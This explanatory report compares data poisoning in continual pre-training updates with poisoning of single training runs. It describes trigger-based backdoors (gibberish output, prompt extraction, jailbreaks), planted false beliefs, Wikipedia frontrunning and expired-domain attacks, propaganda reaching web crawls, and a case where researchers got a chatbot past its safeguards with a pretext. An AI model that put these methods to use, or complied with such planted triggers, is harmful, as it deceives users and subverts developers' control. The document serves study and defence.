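# Poisoned data in continual pre-training of language models, compared with attacks on a single training run

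## How language models are trained and updated, and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning is the insertion of false or malicious text into the material from which a machine-learning model learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn mostly from text on the open web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can target the long training run that first produces a model, or a later round in which the developer trains the existing model on newer text. Researchers have studied poisoned first runs at a fair scale, but they have done only a few small experiments on poisoned updates, and much of what one can say about updates is inference.

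### From random weights to a chatbot

A language model is a neural network defined by a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, the software takes the probability p that the network assigned to the actual next token, computes the loss, −log p, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

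A sentence that names Berlin instead shifts the weights towards predicting Berlin by the same procedure, because the calculation does not check whether a sentence is true. Only what the model has already learned from other documents works against this shift.

A static run is one pass of such training, from random weights to a finished base model, on a dataset that the developer fixes in advance. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on 8 trillion tokens, with roughly 4.7 million tokens per weight update once training reached full speed. During the run, developers save copies of the current weights, called checkpoints.

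A base model does little more than continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on example conversations, followed by a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training datasets are comparatively small and developers often check them by hand, so outsiders who want to plant text target the earlier stages.

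### How an update works

A trained model becomes outdated, and retraining it from scratch for every batch of new text is expensive. Continual pre-training (CPT), which continues a trained model's next-token training on new text, costs less. Each round of CPT is called an update. Developers use updates to add facts that are newer than the original dataset, or to improve the model in a field or language that the dataset barely covered.

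The practice predates chatbots. In 2020 Gururangan and colleagues gave RoBERTa, an older model that learned by filling in masked words, further training on text from particular domains. With generative models a technical obstacle appeared. The learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step moves the weights, is high early in a run and very low at its end. A developer who keeps lowering it through one update after another ends up with a model that hardly changes at all. Gupta and colleagues, in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), therefore studied how to raise the rate again, which they called re-warming, on a 410-million-parameter model that moved from one large web dataset, the Pile, to a newer one, SlimPajama. The same group then worked this out into a full procedure, which Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually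 Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested on hundreds of billions of tokens:

1. Load the weights of the trained model in place of random ones.
2. Raise the learning rate again, to around the peak of the first run.
3. Train on the new text, with some of the old dataset mixed in so that the model forgets less of it. They used 5% old data where both datasets were English, and 25% where the new text was German.
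4. Lower the rate again until the update ends.

Models updated in this way matched the final loss and average benchmark score of models trained from scratch on both datasets together, while using a fraction of the computation. The group showed this for both languages at 405 million parameters, but only for English at 10 billion.

Rather than re-warming the learning rate, Parmar and colleagues started their updates of the NVIDIA model at the low rate where its first run had ended, and let it fall to a hundredth of that. Over 300 billion further tokens, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 55.7, partly because they changed the data mixture near the end. The higher or re-warmed rates they tried lowered accuracy. Re-warming probably did not help here because nearly all of their text came from the same sources as the first run, so the model had less new material to adapt to. The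 choice of learning rate matters for poisoning because the rate scales every adjustment to the weights, including those from false sentences.

The size of updates varies just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which continued training its DeepSeek-V2 model on 6 trillion tokens, 30% of them old data, from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate was lowered. An update of that size is as large as many first runs. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) still names forgetting as the main risk of CPT and mixing in old data as a widely used remedy.

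Researchers now use more terms for the stages of training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as a stage between pre-training and post-training that improves particular skills such as mathematics or coding. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), mid-training keeps general text in the mixture while continued pre-training typically switches to the new text entirely, but in practice both are often just additional next-token training with different mixtures and schedules. For poisoning, the date on which the developer collected the text matters more than the name of the stage.

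### What companies disclose about their released models

The companies behind the best-known models mostly do not disclose whether they update them in this way or retrain them. The closest thing to a common record is the summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to indicate whether they continuously train the model on new data after the last collection date.

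OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states the same about GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.5 summary puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens and dates some of the data to no later than February 2026. OpenAI released the model in April. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment by a group that grades these summaries, noted that an earlier version did not answer the question about continuous training. OpenAI still had not answered it in the late July version.

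Google makes the same declaration for Gemini 3 Pro in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). In the summary, Google adds that every later member of the family, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, builds on Gemini 3 Pro, and that it "may periodically update models" after the cut-off date of January 2025. Google does not say there whether the later models had further next-token training on newer text or only different post-training.

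These declarations leave room for CPT. The Commission's form asks about earlier models only if they are already on the EU market, so a company could keep an unreleased base model, train it further every few months, and leave the field empty. "Prior model" seems to be a broader term, but neither company defines it. The February date does not prove that GPT-5.5 had a late update, because the summaries also cover post-training data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the group found and 46 models for which it found none. Recipes for CPT have been published, but its role in the leading commercial models is unknown.

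### Backdoors and triggerless falsehoods

Data poisoning changes a model's weights, whereas false text in a search result or a prompt affects one answer and leaves the model unchanged. There are two families of poisoning attack, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. In the simplest of their attacks, the poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a user's message contained the trigger and the reply was random characters. A model that has learned this pattern answers normally until somebody types the trigger, and then produces gibberish. They point out that a website owner might want this, to stop chatbots from reusing the site's pages. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because testers do not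 know what to type.

A triggerless falsehood is a false claim that a model learns in training and that affects its answers to ordinary questions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then asked them about France. Anyone who asks can get the wrong answer, and can notice the error if they already know the right one. No attacker is needed, since a rumour that many people repeat in good faith enters a dataset in the same form. Updates are especially exposed to triggerless falsehoods because their purpose is to teach a model new claims, and a filter that removed every claim contradicting what the model had already learned would also remove real news.

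### Two numbers that both go by "ratio"

The poison rate is the fraction of tokens in the whole training corpus that are poisoned. The false share is the fraction of training statements about one fact that are false.

If an update of one billion tokens contains 1,000 sentences that name the capital of France, each 20 tokens long, and 500 of them name Marseille, the false share is 50%. The false sentences total 10,000 tokens, so the poison rate is 0.001%. If everything except those 1,000 sentences were removed from the update, the false share would stay at 50%, but the poison rate would rise to 50%.

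The main experiment on poisoned updates is at that second extreme. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) updated already trained models only on true and false statements about a small set of facts, and varied their "poison ratio" from 0.1 to 1.0. This ratio is a false share, the fraction of those statements that are false. The 0.1% in the work of Zhang and colleagues is a poison rate, the fraction of all training tokens that are poisoned (100 million out of 100 billion). Because the two figures measure different things, it would be a mistake to compare 50% with 0.1% and conclude that updates need a dose 500 times larger.

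Tian and Rizoiu also report their doses as a count of false statements per fact (up to 1,000) and as a share of the update's tokens. In one of their experiments, 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of an update of 256,000 tokens (about 45 tokens per passage). The same passages would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in a first run. For a well-known fact, the first run also contains many true statements, which none of these figures include.

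### What counts as a changed belief

Researchers speak of a model's "belief" in a narrow, measured sense: which of two competing answers the model gives the higher probability. Churina and colleagues compute the log-likelihood difference,

ΔLL = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt).

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Marseille" 0.02, ΔLL is log 30, or about 3.4. If an update changes these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.30, ΔLL falls to about −1.1. A negative ΔLL means the false answer is more probable than the true one, and a change from positive to negative is called a flip. The measure compares only two named answers, so a model can count as believing "Paris" even when most of its probability lies on a third answer. Summing over tokens also puts longer answers at a disadvantage, although Churina and colleagues present the sum as comparable across lengths.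 Tian and Rizoiu divide by the number of tokens.

If a model's answer flips after a poisoned update, the falsehood may not be the cause, because further training of any kind disturbs a model. Researchers therefore compare the poisoned model with a matched control, which receives the same further training with true statements in place of the false ones. In Tian and Rizoiu's version, the two training runs use the same random seed and the same number, position and wording of sentences, and differ only in the capital that the sentences name. They found that most of the loss on a broad test of knowledge also occurred in the control, so comparing the poisoned model only with the original would have made ordinary forgetting look like an effect of the falsehoods.

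To find out whether an effect lasts, experimenters train the poisoned model further. Replay means further training on ordinary text that does not mention the poisoned facts. Correction means further training on true statements of those facts. (Engineers also say "replay" for the old data that they mix into an update, as in step 3 above; the phrase "replay of old data" keeps the two apart.)

### How the two settings differ

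The differences in the table follow from the training procedures and do not measure whether one setting is more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot choose when the model reads the poisoned documents, and they scatter these documents at random through the corpus. An attacker who poisons an update has no more control over the order within it, but the model still reads those documents after everything in the first run.

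| | Static run | Update by continual pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Those of a trained model, which may already give the true answer |
| Corpus size | 8 trillion tokens for the NVIDIA model of Parmar and colleagues | 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens in their recipe; 6 trillion at DeepSeek; far less in the poisoning experiments |
| Chances to insert text | One, before the dataset closes | A new one with every update that takes in fresh text |
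| Attacker's control over order | None; poison lands at random among all other text | None within the update, but all of it comes after the first run |
| What an earlier checkpoint lets the developer compare | A half-trained version of the same model, in which a wrong answer may only mean that the model has not yet learned the fact | A finished model from before the new text arrived, to which the developer can put the same questions |

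## How false web text reaches a first run and later updates

Most web pages never reach a language model. A crawler has to find and save the page, software has to extract its text, and the text has to pass several filters. An update can use the same pipeline as a single training run, so measurements of these steps apply to both, as long as the developer filters both equally strictly.

### From a web page to the training mix

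Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 300 billion pages, and Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion in its October 2026 release alone. The archive leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, or help them by publishing a sitemap, a list of the site's pages.

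Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, so it misses any text that a script loads. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes this happening with Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names. Common Crawl holds many Glassbridge pages, but the investigators found no article text in any they checked, because scripts load the articles.

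Extraction software then strips out menus, footers and other boilerplate, and deduplication removes repeated copies, so identical text on a thousand sites does not become a thousand training documents. The remaining text next goes through filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced text through the filters of Dolma 3, a large open dataset. Dolma 3's rules drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter keeps only English, and a small classifier scores the quality of what is left. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the surviving pages in cleaner prose. Finally, the developer decides how much of each source goes into the training mix.

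None of these steps checks whether a claim is true. Blocklists come closest, since they remove known propaganda sites regardless of what each page claims. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked domains under EU sanctions, including the pro-Russian Pravda network discussed below. They knew of no earlier effort to filter Russian state propaganda from training data.

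### Pages that change before or after collection

Most earlier poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could do this, and found two ways.

A group of researchers used the term split-view poisoning for an attack on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, which each user downloads afresh. The person who made the list saw one version of a page, and a later user may get another. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and change what it serves. The researchers checked ten image datasets, most of them with captions, and found enough expired domains for sale that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, one of the larger datasets. They bought some of the domains, served nothing harmful,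 and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier split-view poisoning and found none.

Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves, so this attack does not apply to a developer who downloads the archive. It could apply to a developer who recrawls a list of trusted sites for every update, because a site may have changed hands since they vetted it. This is an inference from the image datasets; the group did not test text updates.

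Their other attack, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The English edition's snapshots copied articles in a fixed order, so the group could predict to within about half an hour when most articles would be copied. Without making any edits, they combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors revert changes (about a third of reversions took more than an hour). They estimated that, averaged across articles, a well-timed edit had a 6.5% chance of being made before the article was copied and still being there when it was.

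The 6.5% figure is better read as the success rate of one well-timed edit to an average article, although Carlini and colleagues, like many who quote it, describe it as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. They chose cautious timing assumptions, but they expect editing limits and bans to stop anyone from poisoning that much of the encyclopedia. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, mainly because the snapshots of smaller editions are easier to predict. Datasets for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, whereas it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large English dataset.

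### How much of a planted comment survives

Graf and colleagues looked at a much larger part of the web, the comment sections under other people's pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a planted comment ends up in the training data as a product:

The probability that a comment is included in the training data is the probability that the page is open to comments, multiplied by the probability that the extracted text contains the comment if it is posted, and by the probability that the page passes the filters if the comment is extracted.

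To measure the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl for comment sections. To measure the other two, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own short question-and-answer texts, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the same extraction tool and filters as Dolma 3. They posted nothing on the live web, but they confirmed on a private WordPress installation that a posted comment appears in the extracted text.

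| Stage | Share of the pages or comments reaching this stage that get through |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% |
| Deduplication | no further loss |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

(The paper's introduction gives the total as 0.15%.)

Most of the loss has little to do with what a planted comment claims. The great majority of pages have no comments, and the filters judge each page as a whole, so a comment usually survives or disappears with the article above it. One comment that passed the quality filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. When they had GPT-4.1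 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, survival did not significantly improve.

The group points out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, and each affected page would still consist mostly of text written by others. The number of documents may be more informative. Earlier work on backdoors, covered in the next section, succeeded with 250 poisoned documents. At 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to place that many, or about 6,300 if all of them had comment sections.

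These figures probably overstate an attacker's reach. The 3.4% includes all pages with a comment section, even those where only registered users can comment. In a larger count by the same group, 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) allowed posting without an account. If that share holds for the sample, the total for an attacker without accounts falls to about 0.03%. Server-side spam protection, which the scan could not detect, would lower it further. Dolma 3 is only one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly.

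The same method ruled out advertisements as a route for false text. The crawl contained more than a million advertising slots but no text advertisements, because scripts load the advertisements after the page. Even a crawler that ran the scripts on 10,000 pages recovered no text written by an advertiser.

The group had GPT-4o-mini rephrase pages that had already passed the filters. A planted claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, whereas a trigger string survived in 6.7% and a reply of random characters in 1.2%. The rewriting model preserves a page's meaning, including its false claims, so a developer who rewrites web text may remove most backdoors of this kind but keep most falsehoods that need no trigger.

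### What repeated collection changes

When a model is updated with new data, a false page that appeared too late for one dataset, or that one snapshot missed, can still enter the next dataset. A single training run can also draw on many crawls, so the number of snapshots alone does not distinguish it from continual pre-training.

Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker could retry a failed Wikipedia edit, although their 6.5% figure assumes a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of success, one attempt per snapshot would give a 55% chance of at least one success over twelve snapshots. Real attempts would not be independent, since editors watch repeatedly vandalized articles and block the accounts involved, so the 55% is only an illustration. The argument that more snapshots help the attacker is sound, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

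Deduplication may also work less well across updates. It can reduce many copies of a page to one within a dataset, but if a developer deduplicates each update separately, the same page can return in every update, and the model trains on it again. To prevent this, the developer also has to compare new text with the data from earlier rounds. No one has measured how often such repeats occur in practice.

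Updates also give the attacker feedback. In a single training run, the attacker sees the finished model only after the dataset has closed. If the developer keeps updating the model, the attacker can ask the released version about a planted claim and revise the text before the next round. This is also an inference rather than a measured result. The closest measurement is the revision experiment with GPT-4.1, where feedback brought no significant gain, but that feedback came from the filters, not from a model trained on the text.

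There is better evidence that the filters are weak against plausible falsehoods, because the comment and rewriting experiments measured this directly, at least for one pipeline. The claim that the problem is worse for updates again rests on argument, though a fairly strong one. Updates take in recent text, and few other pages may contradict a new false claim yet. Blocklists also lag behind new sites. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* cites a warning from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that AI companies cannot simply block the Pravda network by name because it keeps adding domains.

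### The Pravda network: training, search or missing coverage

The most closely studied real case is the Pravda network, a group of well over a hundred websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and the network published about 3.6 million articles that year. The sites seem to have very few readers, and The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 daily visitors to one of them. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the real audience might be language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

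In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as evidence that the articles had entered the training data, but the test could not show that, because a chatbot may also repeat a claim that its search tool has just found on a web page, or that it has guessed.

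Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a smaller test with a published list of questions. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeatedly and from two countries, and coded 416 answers by hand. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting a claim as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's percentage and the 5% found here come from different questions and chatbots, so they do not show a decline.

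All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Answers to broad questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore favour a different explanation, the data void, in which a search tool returns whatever exists because reliable outlets have written nothing about a claim.

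This is good evidence about search, but it does not rule out an effect through training. A model does not cite the documents it trained on, so a falsehood learned in training would not come with a link to a Pravda site. Of the 21 false answers, 17 did not use a Pravda link as support. About two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, which never cited the network. Those answers could have come from other websites, training or guesswork, and the study's design gives no way to tell which.

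Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. Lawfare describes how a false story that many fringe sites have repeated can fill a void. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids on purpose, because it republishes material whether or not Western media cover the subject, but they cannot rule it out. Voids would matter in training too, because if hardly anyone else has written about a claim, close to 100% of the text about it can be false even at a tiny poison rate.

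A much larger study fits the data-void explanation less well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void should not exist. Only 1% of the hostile citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, and citations of hostile sources did not increase before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants select sources. Missing coverage may still explain the rare citations of Pravda.

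The most direct evidence about training comes from DFRLab's audit, which found that Common Crawl held 37 pages of the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if a single crawl of two billion pages contained all of them, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their presence in the archive also does not prove that any developer trained on them. The investigators wanted to test for this in a large base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. But the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda content existed.

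DFRLab was able to test whether Llama would reproduce older propaganda, with mixed results. Llama completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. Llama reproduced nothing from a site run by the Russian Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always reach the model, which is plausible, but a model can also train on a page without memorising it. A model that can reproduce the RT article does not necessarily repeat its claim when somebody asks about the laboratories.

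State propaganda can therefore get through a major developer's filters, but nobody has shown that training on the Pravda network's pages has changed a model's answers. Blocking the network's domains might not keep out all of its claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to its sites among Wikipedia's sources, and editors may have copied claims along with the links. Updates are the natural place to look for an effect, because a dataset that closed in November 2024 could have taken almost nothing from the English-language site through Common Crawl, whereas an update a year later could have taken in tens of thousands of pages. To detect the effect, researchers would need to question the checkpoints from before and after such an update with search switched off. None of these audits had access to such a pair.

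## Experiments that poison a single pre-training run

Pre-training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers first studied whether poison persists in models that were already trained. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in such models through supervised fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and found that later safety training mostly failed to remove them. Zhang and colleagues questioned whether a real attacker would have access at that stage, and tested whether a backdoor also survives when the attacker can only add a small amount of poisoned text to the pre-training data.

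### Four attacks on OLMo models

They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with the code and dataset of OLMo, an open-source language model. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison in the main experiments. They then turned every model into a chatbot with SFT and DPO, using public datasets of helpful and harmless conversations.

All four attacks used imitation chats. An outsider would not know how the developer formats chats in post-training, so the group wrote the imitations in the formats of five other models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used a different format for the real post-training.

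| Attack | Poisoned chats | Test of the finished chatbot | Result at a poison rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | A trigger, then a reply of random characters | Share of replies that a separate model, Llama 3 8B, rates as gibberish | Up to 100% gibberish when the prompt contains the trigger |
| Context extraction (prompt stealing) | A question and a trigger, then a reply that repeats the question | Share of the prompt that the best of ten replies reproduces | More leakage than a hand-written attack gets from unpoisoned models, except at 604 million parameters |
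| Jailbreak | A harmful request and a trigger, then a harmful reply | Share of replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No measurable increase |
| Belief manipulation | A question that compares two things, then a reply that always favours the same one; no trigger | Share of comparisons in which the planted answer is more probable than its opposite | A consistent shift towards the planted answers |

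The gibberish test uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. A reply counts as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100, which means that Llama assigned its average token a probability below 1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' replies were no more likely to be gibberish than those of unpoisoned models.

The denial-of-service attack worked so well that the group used it to look for the lowest effective poison rate, pre-training more models at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens out of 100 billion. They did not repeat this search for the other attacks.

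Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned chatbot still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after SFT and DPO. For most attacks, they examined the base models only through sample outputs, because base models are hard to test with chat questions. Their results therefore show that an effect remained after post-training, but not how much of it post-training removed.

### Why the jailbreak failed

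The models never reliably learned the jailbreak, even before safety training. When a prompt contained the trigger, they often produced incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor, and contrasted this with the findings of Hubinger and colleagues. They withdrew that claim in the final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

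Repeating a prompt or emitting random characters is a simple pattern, but a harmful answer has to be coherent and fit the request. The models may have been too weak to produce such answers. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. The group acknowledges that a stronger model or a higher poison rate might give a different result. The older explanation still appears in summaries such as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, which lists the jailbreak as an attack that did not persist as strongly as the others. The experiment cannot show how well a jailbreak backdoor persists, because there was no working backdoor for post-training to remove.

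### False comparisons without a trigger

Belief manipulation is the closest of the four attacks to a poisoned update because it needs no trigger. The group chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For each pair of products, they picked which one to favour at random (HP over Epson, Citroen over Renault). For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

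For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, and two opposite answers to each question. Forty of the questions went into the training text together with the planted answer. The researchers held back the other ten for the test, in which they computed the probability of both answers to each question. The attack succeeded on a question if

p(planted answer | question) > p(opposite answer | question).

This is the same as asking whether ΔLL is negative when the planted answer is false. Length should hardly distort the comparison, because the two answers tend to contain the same words in a different order (for example, "Citroen offers better roadside assistance programs than Renault" and the same sentence with the brands swapped).

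For both products and facts, the poisoned chatbots preferred the planted answer more often than unpoisoned chatbots did. Zhang and colleagues report the increases only in charts whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the increases were at most about that large. The denial-of-service attack, by comparison, affected nearly every reply. The increases showed no clear pattern across model sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, though the group suspects that incomplete training may have hidden one. They seem to have trained only one model for each combination of attack, dose and size, which makes it hard to tell whether small differences between sizes are due to chance.

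In one printed example, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot is asked whether Texas is larger than California. It replies that Texas is slightly smaller and gives invented areas for both states as support. This is a single selected example, but it shows that a planted preference can produce a fluent answer with made-up evidence.

The comparison model had read no chats about these pairs, so it was not a matched control. This is a smaller problem here than in an update, because both models started from random weights and had no earlier knowledge to forget. For the product pairs, the researchers also picked the favoured side at random, so familiarity with the questions alone would not favour that side. The test is narrower than the word "belief" suggests. The ten held-back questions were about the same pairs as the forty in training, so they measured whether the preference carried over to new wording.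 The researchers did not test whether a model that ranks Mont Blanc as higher than Everest also gives wrong answers to related questions, such as what the highest point in Asia is.

### How much poison each pair received

Many claims shared the 100 million poisoned tokens, and Zhang and colleagues do not state how they divided them. They list seven poisoning settings in total, which matches four doses of denial of service and one run each for the other three attacks, so the products and facts probably shared a run at each size. If they split the tokens evenly over the 100 pairs, each pair received about 1 million, or 0.001% of the corpus. (With separate runs for products and facts, it would be 2 million.)

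A chat as short as their example about Citroen and Renault takes up roughly 40 tokens with its formatting. At that length, 1 million tokens hold 25,000 chats. There were only 40 training questions per pair, so the model would have read each one more than 600 times, or fewer if the chats were longer. This estimate suggests a weakness in the design, because deduplication would remove most exact copies. A real attacker would need many differently worded versions of the same claim. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier pre-training attacks in general for ignoring how poison interacts with the developer's filtering.

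The share of text about each fact that was false is also unknown. The corpus must have contained a good deal of true text about Everest, but it may have contained hardly any about some of the rarer comparisons. Without counts of the true and false text, one cannot tell whether the model gave the planted answers where they outnumbered the true ones or where the true ones were absent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned, and Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's training data. Zhang and colleagues multiply these figures to get up to 0.27%. This assumes that the attacker edits practically every article, and it depends on how much weight a developer gives Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same multiplication gives about 0.004%, although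 this mixes a share of documents with a share of tokens. That would be far too little for the main experiments, but more than the lowest dose at which denial of service worked.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used text much closer to what a reader might find on the web. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write fake medical articles that recommended treatments against accepted practice, played down risks or invented side effects. They got past the model's safeguards by claiming that the articles would help to fight misinformation. In the supplement, they put the cost of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, at less than $100.

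The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on the Pile, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data, and for the other six, fake articles about general medicine, medications or neurosurgery replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with poison rates as low as 0.001%. Most of the Pile's mentions of medical concepts are in papers and abstracts from PubMed, a government-run database of biomedical research, so the poisoned models were also trained on a great deal of sound medical text.

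To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue short openings, such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks". Human reviewers judged hundreds of the resulting passages. This test is more natural than a choice between two fixed answers, but its results depend on the reviewers' judgement and on which openings the researchers chose.

Harmful passages became more common even at the lowest dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' finding that 1 million tokens of vaccine misinformation out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at a poison rate of 0.001%, and that the models also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the fake articles did not target. The two percentages are hard to combine because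 neither account gives the rate for a clean model or makes clear whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The dose that produced a detectable effect was a hundredth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used for belief manipulation, although they had divided their poisoned data among many claims.

The poisoned models did as well as the clean one on the standard benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used, which covered word prediction, common sense and several sets of medical exam questions. Such benchmarks contain few questions about any particular planted claim. Models this small also usually score little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores may have had little room to fall. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark average is not enough to clear a model for medical use.

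The group also tried to repair poisoned models after training. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced harmful output. They call these tests rudimentary and note that their models had not learned to follow instructions, so a prompt or an abstract might help more with an assistant that has.

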